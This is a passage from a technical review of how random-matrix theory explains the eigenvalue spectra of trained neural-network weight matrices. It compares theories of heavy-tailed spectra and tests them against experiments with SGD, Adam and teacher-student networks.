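Isotropic noise would widen the bulk in this way and keep it on a Marchenko–Pastur curve. Aarts and colleagues suggest that Brownian motion may have further randomized the lower part of the spectrum. That is plausible, but the mean gradient can also enlarge the weights, and the two causes are hard to separate without measuring the gradient noise. The theory did not predict the tail, because that would require knowing the potential for each eigenvalue, which nobody has calculated for a transformer. Aarts and colleagues also did not explain why the share of the spectrum under the Marchenko–Pastur curve failed to fall steadily during training.

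Nor did the experiment test the √(η/B) scaling, which Aarts and colleagues did not expect to hold in its simple form with AdamW.

### What the gaps can show

In the transformer, the gaps matched the surmise before training began. Random starting weights already produce such gaps, so finding them after training cannot show that training followed Dyson's equation, or even that the network was trained.

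Training without noise would give the same result, because the eigenvalues of a smoothly changing symmetric matrix also repel each other. They generally do not cross, which *Spectral Edge Dynamics* traces to von Neumann and Wigner in 1929. Wigner gaps can therefore appear in an untrained matrix, in one trained by noisy steps, and in one that follows a smooth path.

Thamm and colleagues showed that the gaps depend little on learning. Besides the "lazy" network and its ordinary counterpart, they trained a "rich" version whose weights moved further, controlling the movement with a scaling factor in the output and the loss. The rich network classified 52.7 per cent of CIFAR10 test images correctly. The gaps in the second hidden layer agreed with the surmise in all three networks.

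The rich network did differ from the ordinary one in other properties of the same layer. It had more large singular values, and its singular vectors departed from randomness at the bottom of the spectrum as well as at the top. The lazy layer had also learned something, because restoring its starting weights reduced the network's accuracy from 50.4 to 42.3 per cent, but this learning was not detectable in the gaps or the singular vectors of the full matrix.

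Unfolding removes the average gap, which is the most informative part of the data because it is where η/B has its effect according to Dyson's equation. In the Boltzmann machine, Aarts and colleagues could measure the raw gap because each pair had a known common target and was well separated from the others. A trained layer has no such pairs. Its average gap depends mostly on how the loss has spread out the eigenvalues, so one would have to subtract that effect to see the contribution of the noise.

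Gaps that violated the Wigner surmise would be more informative. If a layer had split into two unconnected blocks of equal size, each acting on its own inputs, eigenvalues from different blocks would not repel each other. About 5 per cent of all gaps would then be shorter than a tenth of the average gap, compared with 0.8 per cent under the surmise. With many such blocks, the share would approach 9.5 per cent, the value for independent points. Gaps that follow the surmise therefore make it unlikely that a layer consists of many separate blocks.

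The gaps can also be used to test the strength of the repulsion. Olsen and colleagues' equation has half the repulsion. If noise with this weaker repulsion had dominated training for long enough, the exponents that Thamm and colleagues fitted to the gaps should have moved from 1 towards 0.5. Their lowest exponent was 0.79 (standard error 0.09), and the exponent for AlexNet's first fully connected layer was 0.96 (standard error 0.04). There is no sign of such a shift in these measurements, but they don't separate the effect of training on the exponent from that of the starting weights.

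### Three regimes of training

In 2025, Park and colleagues studied when the gaps stop growing, rather than their shape. They used the three-layer network described in the previous section, which has 3 inputs, hidden layers of 32 and 16 units, and one output. For each combination of η/B and starting weights, they trained 100 students, each with a different teacher. Their diagram has η/B on the vertical axis and 1/σ_W, from 1/256 to 8, on the horizontal axis, where σ_W² is the variance of the starting weights multiplied by the number of inputs to the layer.

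They found three regimes and named them after the phases of magnetic materials. The last column of the table concerns the network's features, which are the outputs of its last hidden layer.

| Regime | Conditions | Eigenvalues | Final test loss | Features after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered (ferromagnetic) | Low η/B, small starting weights | Settle near the teacher's | Low, down to about 10⁻⁷ | Unlike those at the start, aligned with the target |
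| Jammed (spin glass) | Low η/B, large starting weights | Move slowly without converging | High | Still similar to those at the start |
| Noise-dominated (paramagnetic) | High η/B | Keep spreading apart | High, up to about 0.1 | Unlike those at the start, not aligned with the target |

The boundary between the ordered and jammed regimes comes from an argument about the activation function, not from Dyson's equation. Each hidden unit applies the hyperbolic tangent function, which flattens out near −1 and 1, to a weighted sum of its inputs. If the sums are Gaussian with a variance below 1/2, the most common output is 0, where the function is steep and gradients are large. Above 1/2, the distribution of outputs has two peaks, and at much larger variances most units operate on the flat parts of the function, where learning almost stops. If the variance of the sums is σ_W², the boundary is at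 1/σ_W = √2, or about 1.4. The argument requires an activation function that flattens out on both sides, and Park and colleagues expect a different diagram for functions that flatten out on only one.

The boundary of the noise-dominated regime does come from the eigenvalue equation, through the balance of pull and repulsion. The average gap settles only if the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio exceeds η/B divided by the gap. Park and colleagues estimated the starting gap from the Marchenko–Pastur edges, obtaining about 0.003 for their smallest starting weights (σ_W = 1/8). They then drew lines where 68, 95 and 99.7 per cent of the students met the condition for convergence. The 68 per cent line follows the transition to the noise-dominated regime well, especially in the map of similarity between final and initial features. The stricter lines enclose the ordered regime.

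The match is less impressive as a prediction because Park and colleagues measured the signal-to-noise ratio at the end of training, a measurement they acknowledge is needed to find the boundary. A student may have a poor ratio because it failed to settle, so the condition partly restates the outcome. Park and colleagues recommend small starting weights and the largest η/B within the ordered regime, which should give fast training and good convergence.

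Park and colleagues also varied the vertical axis only through the learning rate, from 1/8 to 256, with the batch size fixed at 4. The boundary at η/B of about 1 therefore corresponds to a learning rate of about 4. Plain gradient descent, which has no batch noise, also becomes unstable when the learning rate exceeds 2 divided by the curvature of the loss, and the experiment cannot separate that instability from spreading caused by batch noise. Repeating it with a batch size of 64 would help separate them. The boundary should move to a learning rate 16 times higher if it depends on η/B, and stay where it is if it depends on the learning rate alone.

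The diagram also gives no information about the tail, because Park and colleagues did not study the density of the eigenvalues. The teachers had random weights, whose eigenvalues follow a Marchenko–Pastur curve between roughly 0.09 and 2.9, so a student that learned perfectly would have no heavy tail.

### Forecasts for the largest singular values

Olsen and colleagues used larger matrices and ordinary data. They trained a small GPT-2, a vision transformer and a network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units with SGD. At the start of training, the singular values in their example fitted the Marchenko–Pastur prediction. By batch 200, more values were near the upper edge than predicted, and by batch 400 a persistent shoulder of large values had formed beyond that edge.

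One test compared the eight largest singular values of a layer in the 1,024-unit network, trained on CIFAR10, with a forecast over 800 batches. The forecast reproduced the quick rise of the leading values and the slower rise of the others until about batch 300, then drifted away from the true values as the tail began to form.

The agreement up to that point is weaker support for the theory than it appears. The forecasting program starts with the singular vectors of the initial matrix. At every batch, it projects the actual gradient onto the current vectors and updates the singular values and vectors. To a first approximation, this projection gives the change in a singular value whatever the statistics of the noise. The program avoids decomposing the whole matrix at every step, but it needs the gradient of each batch, so it cannot predict where training will lead.

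Olsen and colleagues attribute the later drift to anisotropic noise, which their equation leaves out. The drift could also come from how their program updates the singular vectors. It mixes each vector only with the other seven, so the eight vectors never leave the eight-dimensional space they spanned at the start. Because the starting weights are random, there is no reason to expect that space to contain the directions needed later in training. Once the layer develops large singular values in new directions, the forecast will miss them. This could produce errors just as a tail forms, even if the noise were isotropic. Allowing the program's vectors to rotate out of that space would show which explanation is right.

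They also fitted their predicted stationary distribution to the observed singular values. The fitted distribution reproduced the general shape but greatly underpredicted the counts in the tail. They estimated the diffusion constant from the distance between the largest and the median singular value, which is part of what the distribution should explain, so the fit is not fully independent of the data.

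Olsen and colleagues also rearranged the eigenvalue equation to isolate the noise, and found that repulsion was the dominant term and strongly correlated with the others. They took the correlation as proof that batch noise reinforces the natural repulsion. But the rearranged equation gives the repulsion sum, Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ − λⱼ), a coefficient of 1, while their theorem gives it 2ηD, which is far smaller. For a random 1,024 × 1,024 matrix with their starting weights, the largest eigenvalue is about 4 and the sum is about 2,000. With a coefficient of 1, repulsion would move that eigenvalue by 2,000 in one unit of time. The repulsion term dominates because the 2ηD coefficient was omitted, so the analysis does not show the true size of the repulsion.

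Their last experiment varied the learning rate of the vision transformer from 0.001 to 0.1. The distance between the largest and median singular values generally increased with the learning rate, most steeply in the second feed-forward matrix of layer 1 and least in the output layer. Beyond some point, however, raising the learning rate reduced this distance. More noise could explain the increase, but so could the fact that weights move further in the same number of steps when the learning rate is higher. Martin and Mahoney's batch-size experiment has the same ambiguity.

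### Larger models and adaptive optimisers

The tests establish repulsion and the √(η/B) scaling in very small models, where the noise came from sampling or was added by hand. The table shows what each test varied.

| Model | Eigenvalues in the matrix | Learning rate and batch size varied separately? | √(η/B) scaling of the gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann machine | 10 | Yes | Confirmed |
| Teacher and student, one layer | 2 | Yes | Confirmed, with artificial noise |
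| Nano-GPT | 16 | No | Not tested |
| Teacher and student, three layers | 16 | No, batch size fixed at 4 | Not tested |
| Image classifier with 1,024-unit layers | About 1,000 | No | Not tested |

The scaling has not been tested in any of the models in which a tail appeared. These models are also much smaller than the networks in Martin and Mahoney's survey. A single fully connected layer of AlexNet has more than 100 times as many weights as the whole nano-GPT.

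Large language models normally use adaptive optimisers, for which the effect of batch size is unsettled. In *A Solvable Model of Adaptive Learning Rate Rescaling* (2026), the effective learning rate grows almost in proportion to the batch size at first, then more slowly. The ratio of effective learning rate to batch size would then be nearly constant for small batches and fall for large ones. Increasing the batch size could therefore leave the noise almost unchanged when batches are small and weaken it when they are large.

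*The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) tests empirically how learning rates and weight decays should change with batch size. It uses Muon, an optimiser that makes all the singular values of each update roughly equal, for the hidden weight matrices and AdamW for the remaining parameters. For each learning rate and weight decay, it compares three rules: keep the value fixed as the batch size changes, scale it with the square root of the batch size, or scale it in proportion. The experiments on an enlarged version of CIFAR covered 648 combinations, ranked by validation loss. This ranking shows which settings transfer best from one batch size to another, but it does not measure how widely eigenvalues scatter, and two runs can reach the same loss with different spectra.

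A direct test in a larger model would start many runs from the same trained weights, as Ignashin and colleagues did with a small language model, and record the eigenvalues of each matrix. If the Dyson description holds, the eigenvalues under SGD should spread equally widely across runs with the same η/B, even when the learning rates and batch sizes differ. Repeating the experiment with Adam or Muon would show which combination of learning rate and batch size, if any, determines the spread instead of η/B.

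## Which theories produce a power-law tail

Dyson's equation describes how eigenvalues repel each other and how widely they scatter, but it does not determine whether their density has a power-law tail. The tail depends on where the loss pulls the eigenvalues and on how fast the noise grows with their size. Published theories make different assumptions about both, and some of the tails they describe as power laws are not power laws.

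### Isotropic noise and a linear pull

The simplest pull comes from weight decay, a penalty of c/2 times the sum of the squared weights. If nothing else acts on the weights except isotropic noise, each entry w of W follows

dw = −ηcw dt + √(2ηD) dz,

where dz is a random increment of variance dt and D is the diffusion constant from the derivation of the Wishart process. The pull shrinks the variance of w at a rate of 2ηc times its current value, and the noise adds to it at a rate of 2ηD. The two balance when the variance is D/c. Because no entry affects any other, W ends up as a matrix of independent Gaussian numbers, and its spectrum follows the Marchenko–Pastur law with σ² = mD/c.

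No power-law tail appears before the spectrum reaches its final form either, because the pull only rescales W and the noise keeps its entries independent, as in the Wishart process. Since D is proportional to the noise ratio η/B, raising that ratio stretches the final spectrum without changing its shape. For a 64 × 16 matrix, the edges lie at 16D/c and 144D/c, so the upper edge is always nine times the lower one.

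If the pull is towards a target matrix W* instead of zero, W settles at W* plus Gaussian noise. According to the spike formula from the first section, a large eigenvalue θ² of the target moves to θ² + (1 + r)σ² + rσ⁴/θ². With r = 1/2 and σ² = 1, eigenvalues of 10 and 100 move to 11.55 and 101.5. The noise shifts all large eigenvalues by nearly the same amount, so it preserves the exponent of a power-law tail already in the target but doesn't create a tail.

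The same reasoning extends to other losses. With isotropic noise, the stationary probability of a weight matrix is proportional to exp(−L(W)/D), where L is the loss. Very large weights are then exponentially unlikely unless the loss grows only as the logarithm of their size. With weight decay, the loss grows at least quadratically.

### The gamma law

Olsen and colleagues present their stationary distribution as the first theoretical explanation of the bulk and tail in trained networks. To derive it, they follow a single typical eigenvalue. They drop the repulsion sum from their eigenvalue equation and assume that an average restoring force takes its place:

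dλ = (a − bλ) dt + √(8ηDλ) dz, with a = ηD(m − n + 3).

In a stationary state, no net probability flows past any value of λ. The flow due to the drift must therefore cancel the flow due to the noise, which is half the derivative of the noise variance times the density p:

(a − bλ) p = ½ d(8ηDλ p)/dλ.

The solution is a gamma distribution,

p(λ) ∝ λ^(a/(4ηD) − 1) exp(−bλ/(4ηD)).

The exponential factor controls the upper tail of this density, although Olsen and colleagues describe the density as "gamma-type" with power-law tails. The factor λ^((m − n − 1)/4) matters mainly near zero. For a 64 × 16 matrix the exponent is 11.75, so this factor rises with λ. For a square matrix the exponent is −1/4, and the density falls everywhere. With ℓ = 4ηD/b, the square-matrix density falls by a factor of 9 between 2ℓ and 4ℓ, 65 between 4ℓ and 8ℓ, and about 3,500 between 8ℓ and 16ℓ. A power law would fall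 by the same factor each time λ doubled.

Even the exponential tail results from dropping the repulsion. With the repulsion kept, a linear pull and isotropic noise give the Marchenko–Pastur law, which has a sharp upper edge. The gamma law also depends on how the repulsion is written before it is dropped. The constant part of the exact Wishart drift is 2ηDm in one form and 2ηD(m − n + 1) in the other. For a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix, dropping the repulsion sum from the first form gives a gamma law with a factor of λ^511, and dropping it from the second gives a factor of λ^(−1/2).

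The exponential tail also helps explain why the fitted curve underpredicted the large singular values in Olsen and colleagues' experiment. They attribute this to anisotropic noise, which may contribute, but an exponentially falling curve would underpredict a power-law tail in any case.

### Noise that grows with the weights

In the gamma law, the standard deviation of the noise grows as √λ. If it grows in proportion to λ instead, the outcome is different. Take

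dλ = (a − bλ) dt + sλ dz,

where a, b and s are positive constants. The condition of no net flow becomes (a − bλ)p = ½ d(s²λ²p)/dλ, and its solution is

p(λ) ∝ λ^(−(2 + 2b/s²)) exp(−2a/(s²λ)).

Here the exponential factor tends to 1 for large λ and suppresses only the smallest values, so the upper tail is a true power law with α = 2 + 2b/s².

Noise proportional to λ produces a power law because it multiplies λ by random factors. For large λ, ln λ therefore takes random steps of constant typical size while drifting downwards at a constant rate. In a stationary state, the probability density of ln λ then falls by the same factor for each unit increase in ln λ. This exponential decay in ln λ corresponds to a power-law tail in λ.

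Exponents between 2 and 4, which Martin and Mahoney found in most layers, correspond to a b between 0 and s². At α = 2 the average eigenvalue becomes infinite. Later versions of their theory also treat α = 2 as special, but the equation is only an illustration. It leaves out repulsion, and no one has shown that the eigenvalues of a trained layer follow it.

SGD does contain noise that multiplies the weights. Hodgkinson and Mahoney (2020), in *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization*, start from linear regression, where one step has the form

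w → Aw + B′.

The matrix A and the vector B′ both depend on the batch. A is the identity minus the learning rate times the batch's curvature, so each batch multiplies the weights by a different matrix. Harry Kesten showed in 1973 that such recursions can have power-law stationary distributions even if neither A nor B′ has heavy tails.

Their main theorem covers a wide class of optimisers and losses. It requires the mean logarithm of a step's largest stretching factor to be negative, so that steps shrink distances on average. It also requires that some steps expand all large distances from a reference point. Under these conditions, the weights have a stationary distribution in which the probability that their norm exceeds t lies between two power laws in t. Smaller batches and more varied data tend to make the tail heavier, as do larger learning rates, as long as training remains stable.

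In linear regression, the second condition cannot hold if the batch contains fewer examples than there are inputs, because weights never expand in directions the batch doesn't cover. A separate result by Hodgkinson and Mahoney for this case gives a heavy tail whenever the inputs can take arbitrarily large values, but real inputs such as pixel values are bounded. The curvature in linear regression is never negative, so a step expands a distance only if it overshoots far enough, which requires the learning rate times the curvature to exceed 2. With bounded inputs and a small enough learning rate, no batch overshoots that far and the heavy tail disappears.

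In the single-weight example from the discussion of the Langevin equation, the tail depends strongly on the learning rate η. The batch's curvature H had mean 1 and variance 3.5, and at η = 0.5 the variance of the weight grew without limit. If H is Gaussian, the weight still has a stationary distribution. Its tail exponent μ satisfies Kesten's condition that the average of |1 − ηH| to the power μ equals 1. This gives μ of about 1.7, so the density of the weight falls as |w| to the power −2.7. At η = 0.01, μ is close to 60, and a tail that steep is undetectable in practice.

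These results all describe the size of the weights. Hodgkinson and Mahoney call a proof for spectra "a challenging problem" and leave it to future work. A power-law tail in the distribution of weights over time or across runs need not appear in the spectrum of any single matrix. Suppose we multiply a Gaussian matrix by one random number drawn from a power law. Across many draws, the norm of the matrix has a power-law tail, but each matrix's spectrum still follows the Marchenko–Pastur law.

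Outside machine learning, *Matrix Kesten Recursion, Inverse-Wishart Ensemble and Fermions in a Morse Potential* (Gautié, Bouchaud and Le Doussal, 2021) studies a version of Kesten's recursion in which the multiplied quantities are symmetric matrices. In the limit of small steps, the matrix comes to follow the inverse-Wishart distribution, which is the distribution of the inverse of a Gaussian covariance matrix. The eigenvalues of a finite-size matrix with this distribution have a power-law tail. For a single eigenvalue, the distribution reduces to the density derived above. Multiplicative noise can therefore produce heavy-tailed eigenvalues, but this recursion isn't a model of SGD on a weight matrix.

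Hodgkinson and colleagues later questioned this explanation for trained networks because Kesten's mechanism, in the form studied so far, makes the individual weights heavy-tailed, which they are not in trained networks. They add that the mechanism seems to occur mainly when training is chaotic. They consider it an open question whether a similar recursion could act on the spectrum alone.

### The HTMP ensemble

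Hodgkinson and colleagues assume a probability distribution for the trained network and derive its spectrum from that, rather than following training step by step. They divide the network into features (the activations of the last hidden layer) and coefficients (the weights that combine those features into outputs). In their model, training minimises the expected loss plus a temperature times the divergence from the starting distribution, with separate temperatures for features and coefficients.

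When the coefficients solve a ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on squared weights, this leads to a density for the feature matrix M, the matrix of dot products between the features of different examples:

q(M) ∝ (det M)^(−ν) exp(−ω tr(ΣM⁻¹)) π(M).

The factor π(M) is the density before training, and Σ is the covariance of the labels. The power ν is half the number of outputs times the ratio of the coefficients' temperature to the features' temperature. This is an inverse-Wishart type of density, like the one Gautié and colleagues obtained from a recursion.

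If Σ is the identity, the remaining task is to find the joint density of the N eigenvalues. Hodgkinson and colleagues approximate it by

Π λᵢ^(−ν) exp(−ω/λᵢ) × Π |λᵢ − λⱼ|^(κ/N),

with the second product over pairs. An ordinary symmetric random matrix has κ = N, which gives the usual repulsion with a power of 1. A smaller κ represents a matrix whose eigenvectors are less free to vary, or, in their terms, have lower entropy. In a diagonal matrix with independent entries, for example, the eigenvectors are fixed and the eigenvalues don't repel each other at all.

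For each kind of structure, they choose the κ that brings the approximation closest to the exact density. In the simple cases, this means counting the share of pairs that repel. For two of the structures, they had to estimate κ numerically and fit a formula to the results. The table uses their formulas for a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix divided into blocks of 32 × 32 entries.

| Structure | κ | Power of the repulsion, κ/N |
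|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | 0 | 0 |
| Blocks on the diagonal that share their eigenvectors | About 1 | 0.001 |
| Kronecker-like (eigenvectors built from two smaller sets) | About 2 | 0.002 |
| Independent blocks on the diagonal | 31 | 0.03 |
| No structure | 1,024 | 1 |

As N grows, the suitably scaled spectrum of M⁻¹ approaches the Marchenko–Pastur law if κ grows without limit, however slowly. If κ stays finite, the spectrum approaches the high-temperature Marchenko–Pastur (HTMP) law, which has no upper edge. Besides κ, this law has a parameter analogous to the aspect ratio r.

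### Three sources and two kinds of tail

Hodgkinson and colleagues name three sources of heavy tails: correlations in the data, the temperatures of training and the entropy of the eigenvectors. Σ represents the correlations in the model. If the spectrum of Σ has a power-law tail and the rest of the model has a lighter tail, the spectrum of the feature matrix has a power-law tail with the same exponent as that of Σ.

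They argue that this cannot be the whole explanation, because different architectures trained on the same data would then have the same exponents. Martin and Mahoney's survey supports their argument. AlexNet, ResNet and InceptionV3 were all trained on ImageNet, but the exponents of their fully connected layers range from 2.25 to 5.26.

The temperatures and the eigenvectors act through ν and κ. For features, with Σ equal to the identity, the upper tail is a true power law with

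α = 1 + (κ/2)(1/r − 1).

At a fixed r, a smaller κ gives a heavier tail, which is why Hodgkinson and colleagues link heavy tails to more rigid structure. However, r depends on κ, since they define it as (κ/2)/(ν − κ/2 − 1). Substituting this gives α = ν − κ. If the temperatures, and hence ν, stay the same, weakening the repulsion makes the tail lighter, because the other eigenvalues push the largest ones outwards less strongly. Weaker repulsion therefore produces a heavier tail only if ν also falls.

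Weights behave differently from features. The final layer's weights solve a regression on the features, so WᵀW contains the inverse of the feature matrix. Large eigenvalues of WᵀW correspond to small eigenvalues of M, which the factor exp(−ω/λ) makes very rare. With a mean eigenvalue of 1, the weight spectrum follows

ρ(λ) ∝ λ^(κ/(2r) + κ/2 − 1) exp(−κλ/(2r))

for large λ. Hodgkinson and colleagues call this an exponentially truncated power law, and unlike the gamma law's authors, they state the cut-off explicitly.

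The power-law factor has exponent α = 1 − κ/(2r) − κ/2, which is below 1 for every κ. Fitted exponents mostly lie between 2 and 4, so this factor is still not the power law that Martin and Mahoney measured. If a fit to this spectrum gives an exponent in that range, it is because the exponential factor has already started to steepen the curve. A power law in the weights would have to come from another source, such as the covariance Σ, whose effect this version of the result excludes by assumption.

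To compare the ensemble with trained networks, Hodgkinson and colleagues trained MiniAlexNet with batch sizes from 1,000 down to 5 and fitted the spectrum of its first fully connected layer, which has 1,000 eigenvalues. For large batches, the Marchenko–Pastur law fitted the bulk. For smaller batches, they drew HTMP curves with κ = 5.5 and κ = 1.9, which follow the histograms well by eye, though they report no test of the fit. With κ = 1.9, the curve falls by a factor of roughly 10,000 between four and eight times the mean eigenvalue.

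The derivation doesn't strictly apply to this layer, because it concerns the final layer of a network with many outputs, and MiniAlexNet's final layer has only ten. *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* likewise assumes the HTMP law for every layer and bases a free-energy argument on that law.

Hodgkinson and colleagues also compared the theory with the neural tangent kernel, a feature matrix that records how similarly the network's outputs for two inputs respond to changes in the parameters. They computed it for three image classifiers, each trained on 1,000 pictures. Near zero, its spectrum matched the inverse-gamma shape that the theory predicts. But it already matched before training, when the weight matrices still followed the Marchenko–Pastur law, and the upper tail changed little during training. The heavy tail of these features therefore came mainly from the architecture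 and the data, not from learning.

### Weak repulsion and the Wigner gaps

Neighbouring eigenvalues repel each other much less in this ensemble than in an ordinary random matrix. With N = 1,000 eigenvalues and κ = 5.5, the repulsion has a power of 0.0055 instead of 1. *Poisson statistics for matrix ensembles at large temperature* (2015) proves that when the power times N stays bounded, eigenvalues in a small stretch of the spectrum become independent points as N grows. *Poisson statistics for beta ensembles on the real line at high temperature* (Nakano, 2019) extends the result to general potentials. The gaps between neighbouring eigenvalues should then follow exp(−s) instead of the Wigner surmise.

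Trained networks don't show this. The gaps followed the surmise in the layers that Thamm and colleagues tested and in the nano-GPT. If the HTMP ensemble described the joint distribution of the eigenvalues in those layers, a departure from the surmise would be easy to see.

The structures that motivate a small κ would also disturb the gaps, as the earlier example of a layer split into unconnected blocks showed. Hodgkinson and colleagues also consider a matrix in which only d of the N eigenvectors can vary, and κ is about d²/N. If N is 1,000, a κ of 5.5 requires d to be about 74. The other 926 eigenvalues would be independent, and the gaps would be nearly as irregular as those between random points. These examples weaken the possible reply that κ only summarises the average repulsion between pairs and that the ensemble should be judged by the overall density.

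A heavy-tailed density doesn't require weak repulsion. For example, the Gaussian matrix with correlated columns from the first section has a power-law spectrum, yet its eigenvalues repel each other at full strength. In the Coulomb gas, the potential can spread the eigenvalues over a wide range while neighbours still repel each other. The combination of a long tail and Wigner gaps in trained networks therefore favours an explanation based on the potential, which depends on the loss and the data.

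Thamm and colleagues didn't test the MiniAlexNet layers to which the HTMP curves were fitted, so a direct check is still missing, though it would need no new theory. Hodgkinson and colleagues trained each network three times, which gives about 3,000 gaps between eigenvalues per batch size. Under the surmise, about 24 of these gaps should be shorter than a tenth of the average gap, compared with about 285 if the eigenvalues were independent.

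### A tail in the minimiser

*Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* (Defilippis, Xu and colleagues, 2025) attributes the tail to the solution that minimises the training objective. It analyses a network with d inputs and one hidden layer, whose units square their input. The network's output depends on the weights only through S, a rescaled version of WᵀW. Training the network with squared error and weight decay is equivalent to fitting S directly, with a penalty on the sum of its eigenvalues. That problem is convex, so the path of training doesn't matter as long as it reaches the minimum.

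The network learns from n noisy examples labelled by a teacher with its own matrix S*, whose i-th largest eigenvalue is √d i^(−γ). Defilippis and colleagues found that the learned eigenvalues are those of the sum of S* and a symmetric Gaussian matrix, with a constant subtracted from each and any negative result replaced by zero. The strength of the Gaussian matrix depends on the label noise and the amount of data, and the weight decay sets the constant.

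The teacher's power law determines the exponent of the tail. The number of teacher eigenvalues above x is proportional to x^(−1/γ), so their density falls with

α = 1 + 1/γ.

A γ of 0.8 gives α = 2.25, the value for AlexNet's middle layer. The theory requires γ > 1/2 to keep the teacher's total strength finite, so α is always below 3. The ResNet and DenseNet layers in Martin and Mahoney's survey have exponents of 3.3 to 3.6, outside that range.

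The number of examples affects how much of the power law is visible. With too few examples or too much weight decay, the network learns nothing, and most or all of the eigenvalues are zero. With more data and weak weight decay, the noise forms a bulk and the largest teacher eigenvalues stand out above it. The number that stand out is (4n/(Δd))^(1/(2γ)), where Δ is the variance of the label noise. For d = 1,000, γ = 1, Δ = 1 and 100,000 examples, this gives 20 eigenvalues, which are spaced roughly as a power law requires but are too few to establish one.

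The whole spectrum becomes heavy-tailed only when n is much larger than d^(1 + 2γ), which is a billion in this example. The sequence from bulk and spikes to a heavy tail resembles Martin and Mahoney's phases, and Defilippis and colleagues borrow several of the phase names. Their transition depends on the amount of data and the weight decay, whereas Martin and Mahoney moved between phases by changing the batch size.

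In this model, each part of the spectrum also contributes differently to the error. The bulk is noise the network has fitted, the eigenvalues above it are features the network has learned, and the teacher eigenvalues hidden under the bulk are features it has missed. If the bulk contributes noticeably to the error, the best weight decay is just strong enough to remove the bulk.

Researchers have proved the equations behind the calculation only for a fixed ratio of data to parameters and a fixed weight decay. Defilippis and colleagues conjecture that the equations also hold outside that range. In their simulations with d from 100 to 800, the measured errors agreed closely with the predictions. Defilippis and colleagues trained these networks with L-BFGS, a deterministic optimiser, so the heavy-tailed spectra in their experiments arose without SGD noise.

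The main limitation is that the theory assumes the teacher has a power law. It explains how and under what conditions a network can recover a power law from data, but not why the tasks that real networks learn should have one. The word-count table in an earlier section suggests that some of these tasks do, since its spectrum had α = 2.2 with no network involved.

### Tails in the solution and tails in the dynamics

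| Theory | Upper end of the spectrum | Source of the tail |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic noise, linear pull to zero | Sharp edge | None |
| Gamma law of Olsen and colleagues | Exponential | Omitted repulsion |
| Noise proportional to the eigenvalue | Power law, α = 2 + 2b/s² | Dynamics |
| HTMP, features | Power law, α = ν − κ | Assumed distribution of trained networks |
| HTMP, weights | Exponential | Assumed distribution of trained networks |
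| Shallow networks | Power law, α = 1 + 1/γ | Minimiser of the loss, copied from the target |

Multiplicative noise is the only one of these theories in which a true power-law tail depends on continued random motion. In the shallow-network theory, the tail would remain if the noise stopped. The HTMP ensemble also describes finished networks, because Hodgkinson and colleagues treat its temperatures as parameters of an assumed distribution and don't derive them from η and B.

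Dyson's description can accommodate a heavy tail if the solution that training approaches has one. The loss would pull the eigenvalues towards widely spread targets, and noise and repulsion would set the scatter around them. This accounts for Wigner-distributed gaps between eigenvalues and a heavy tail in the same layer, but the tail then comes from the drift term, which the theory takes as given.

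Changing the noise ratio η/B should distinguish a tail produced by multiplicative noise from one that belongs to the minimiser. In the multiplicative equation, the pull b over one training step is proportional to η and the variance s² is proportional to η²/B, so α − 2 is proportional to B/η. Under this equation, if a layer has α = 3, halving η/B and training until the spectrum settles again should raise α to 4. If the tail belongs to the minimiser, α should stay at 3, apart from small changes where the tail meets the bulk.

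Standard training already includes a rough version of this experiment, because developers usually reduce the learning rate towards zero before they release a network. If the tail depended on multiplicative noise, it would become lighter during that phase, unless the learning rate fell too quickly for the eigenvalues to respond.

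## Training runs that reach heavy tails by different paths

The theories in the previous section differ on whether heavy tails come from noise or from the solution that training approaches. Researchers can test this by fixing the network and data and varying only the training procedure. They have obtained heavy tails this way with small batches, without batch noise, and within ten steps of the start of training.

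### One network, three kinds of spectrum

In *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks*, Wang, Engel and colleagues (2022) trained a network with 1,000 inputs, 1,500 hidden units and one output on 2,000 synthetic examples with Gaussian random inputs. The labels came from a teacher function that depended mainly on one fixed direction of the input, plus random noise. The entries of the 1,500 × 1,000 first weight matrix started as independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1, and every run began from the same weights.

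| Optimiser | Learning rate | Test error | Spectrum after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-batch gradient descent | 5 | 0.364 | Unchanged |
| SGD | 0.1 | 0.369 | Unchanged |
| SGD | 22 | 0.238 | One spike |
| Adam | 0.092 | 0.211 | Heavy tail |

A "lazy" model, which replaces the network with a linear approximation around its starting weights, had a test error of 0.319. The two networks with unchanged spectra did slightly worse, and the other two did clearly better.

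The learning rates for SGD and Adam are not directly comparable. This network divides its output by the square roots of the numbers of inputs and hidden units, which makes the gradients very small, so SGD needs a large learning rate to move the weights. Adam compensates for the size of the gradient, so at a learning rate of 0.092 it can move every weight by nearly a tenth of the weights' typical starting size in a single step.

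Wang and colleagues proved that gradient descent on the first layer leaves the bulk of the spectrum unchanged if the network is wide enough and the learning rate is below a limit. Under these conditions, the sum of the squared changes to the weights is at most a constant times the number of inputs. The sum of the squared starting weights is larger by a factor of about the number of hidden units, so the changes are too small to alter the eigenvalue density of a large matrix. A few eigenvalues can still leave the bulk.

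Wang and colleagues also raised the learning rate of SGD in small steps. The largest eigenvalue stayed at the edge of the bulk until the learning rate passed a threshold, above which a spike appeared. Full-batch gradient descent showed the same transition, but it produced no heavy tail at any learning rate at which training converged.

The runs in the table differ in both optimiser and learning rate, so they cannot separate the two effects, but further runs help to do so. Adam with a small learning rate produced only one spike, while AdaGrad, an older adaptive optimiser, produced a heavy tail. A few large Adam steps followed by SGD with a small learning rate also produced a heavy tail, so large adaptive steps early in training were enough to cause one.

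A small convolutional network trained on a two-category version of CIFAR gave a similar ordering, although Wang and colleagues examined its neural tangent kernel rather than its weights. The kernel's spectrum did not change under full-batch gradient descent (79 per cent test accuracy), developed a heavier tail under SGD (84 per cent) and changed most under Adam (86.4 per cent).

### The target function in the singular vectors

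In the run with one spike, the spike's singular vector aligned with the teacher's direction. The Adam run had a lower test error, but its leading singular vector did not align strongly with the teacher's direction. Wang and colleagues suggest that useful information was spread over several of the largest eigenvalues.

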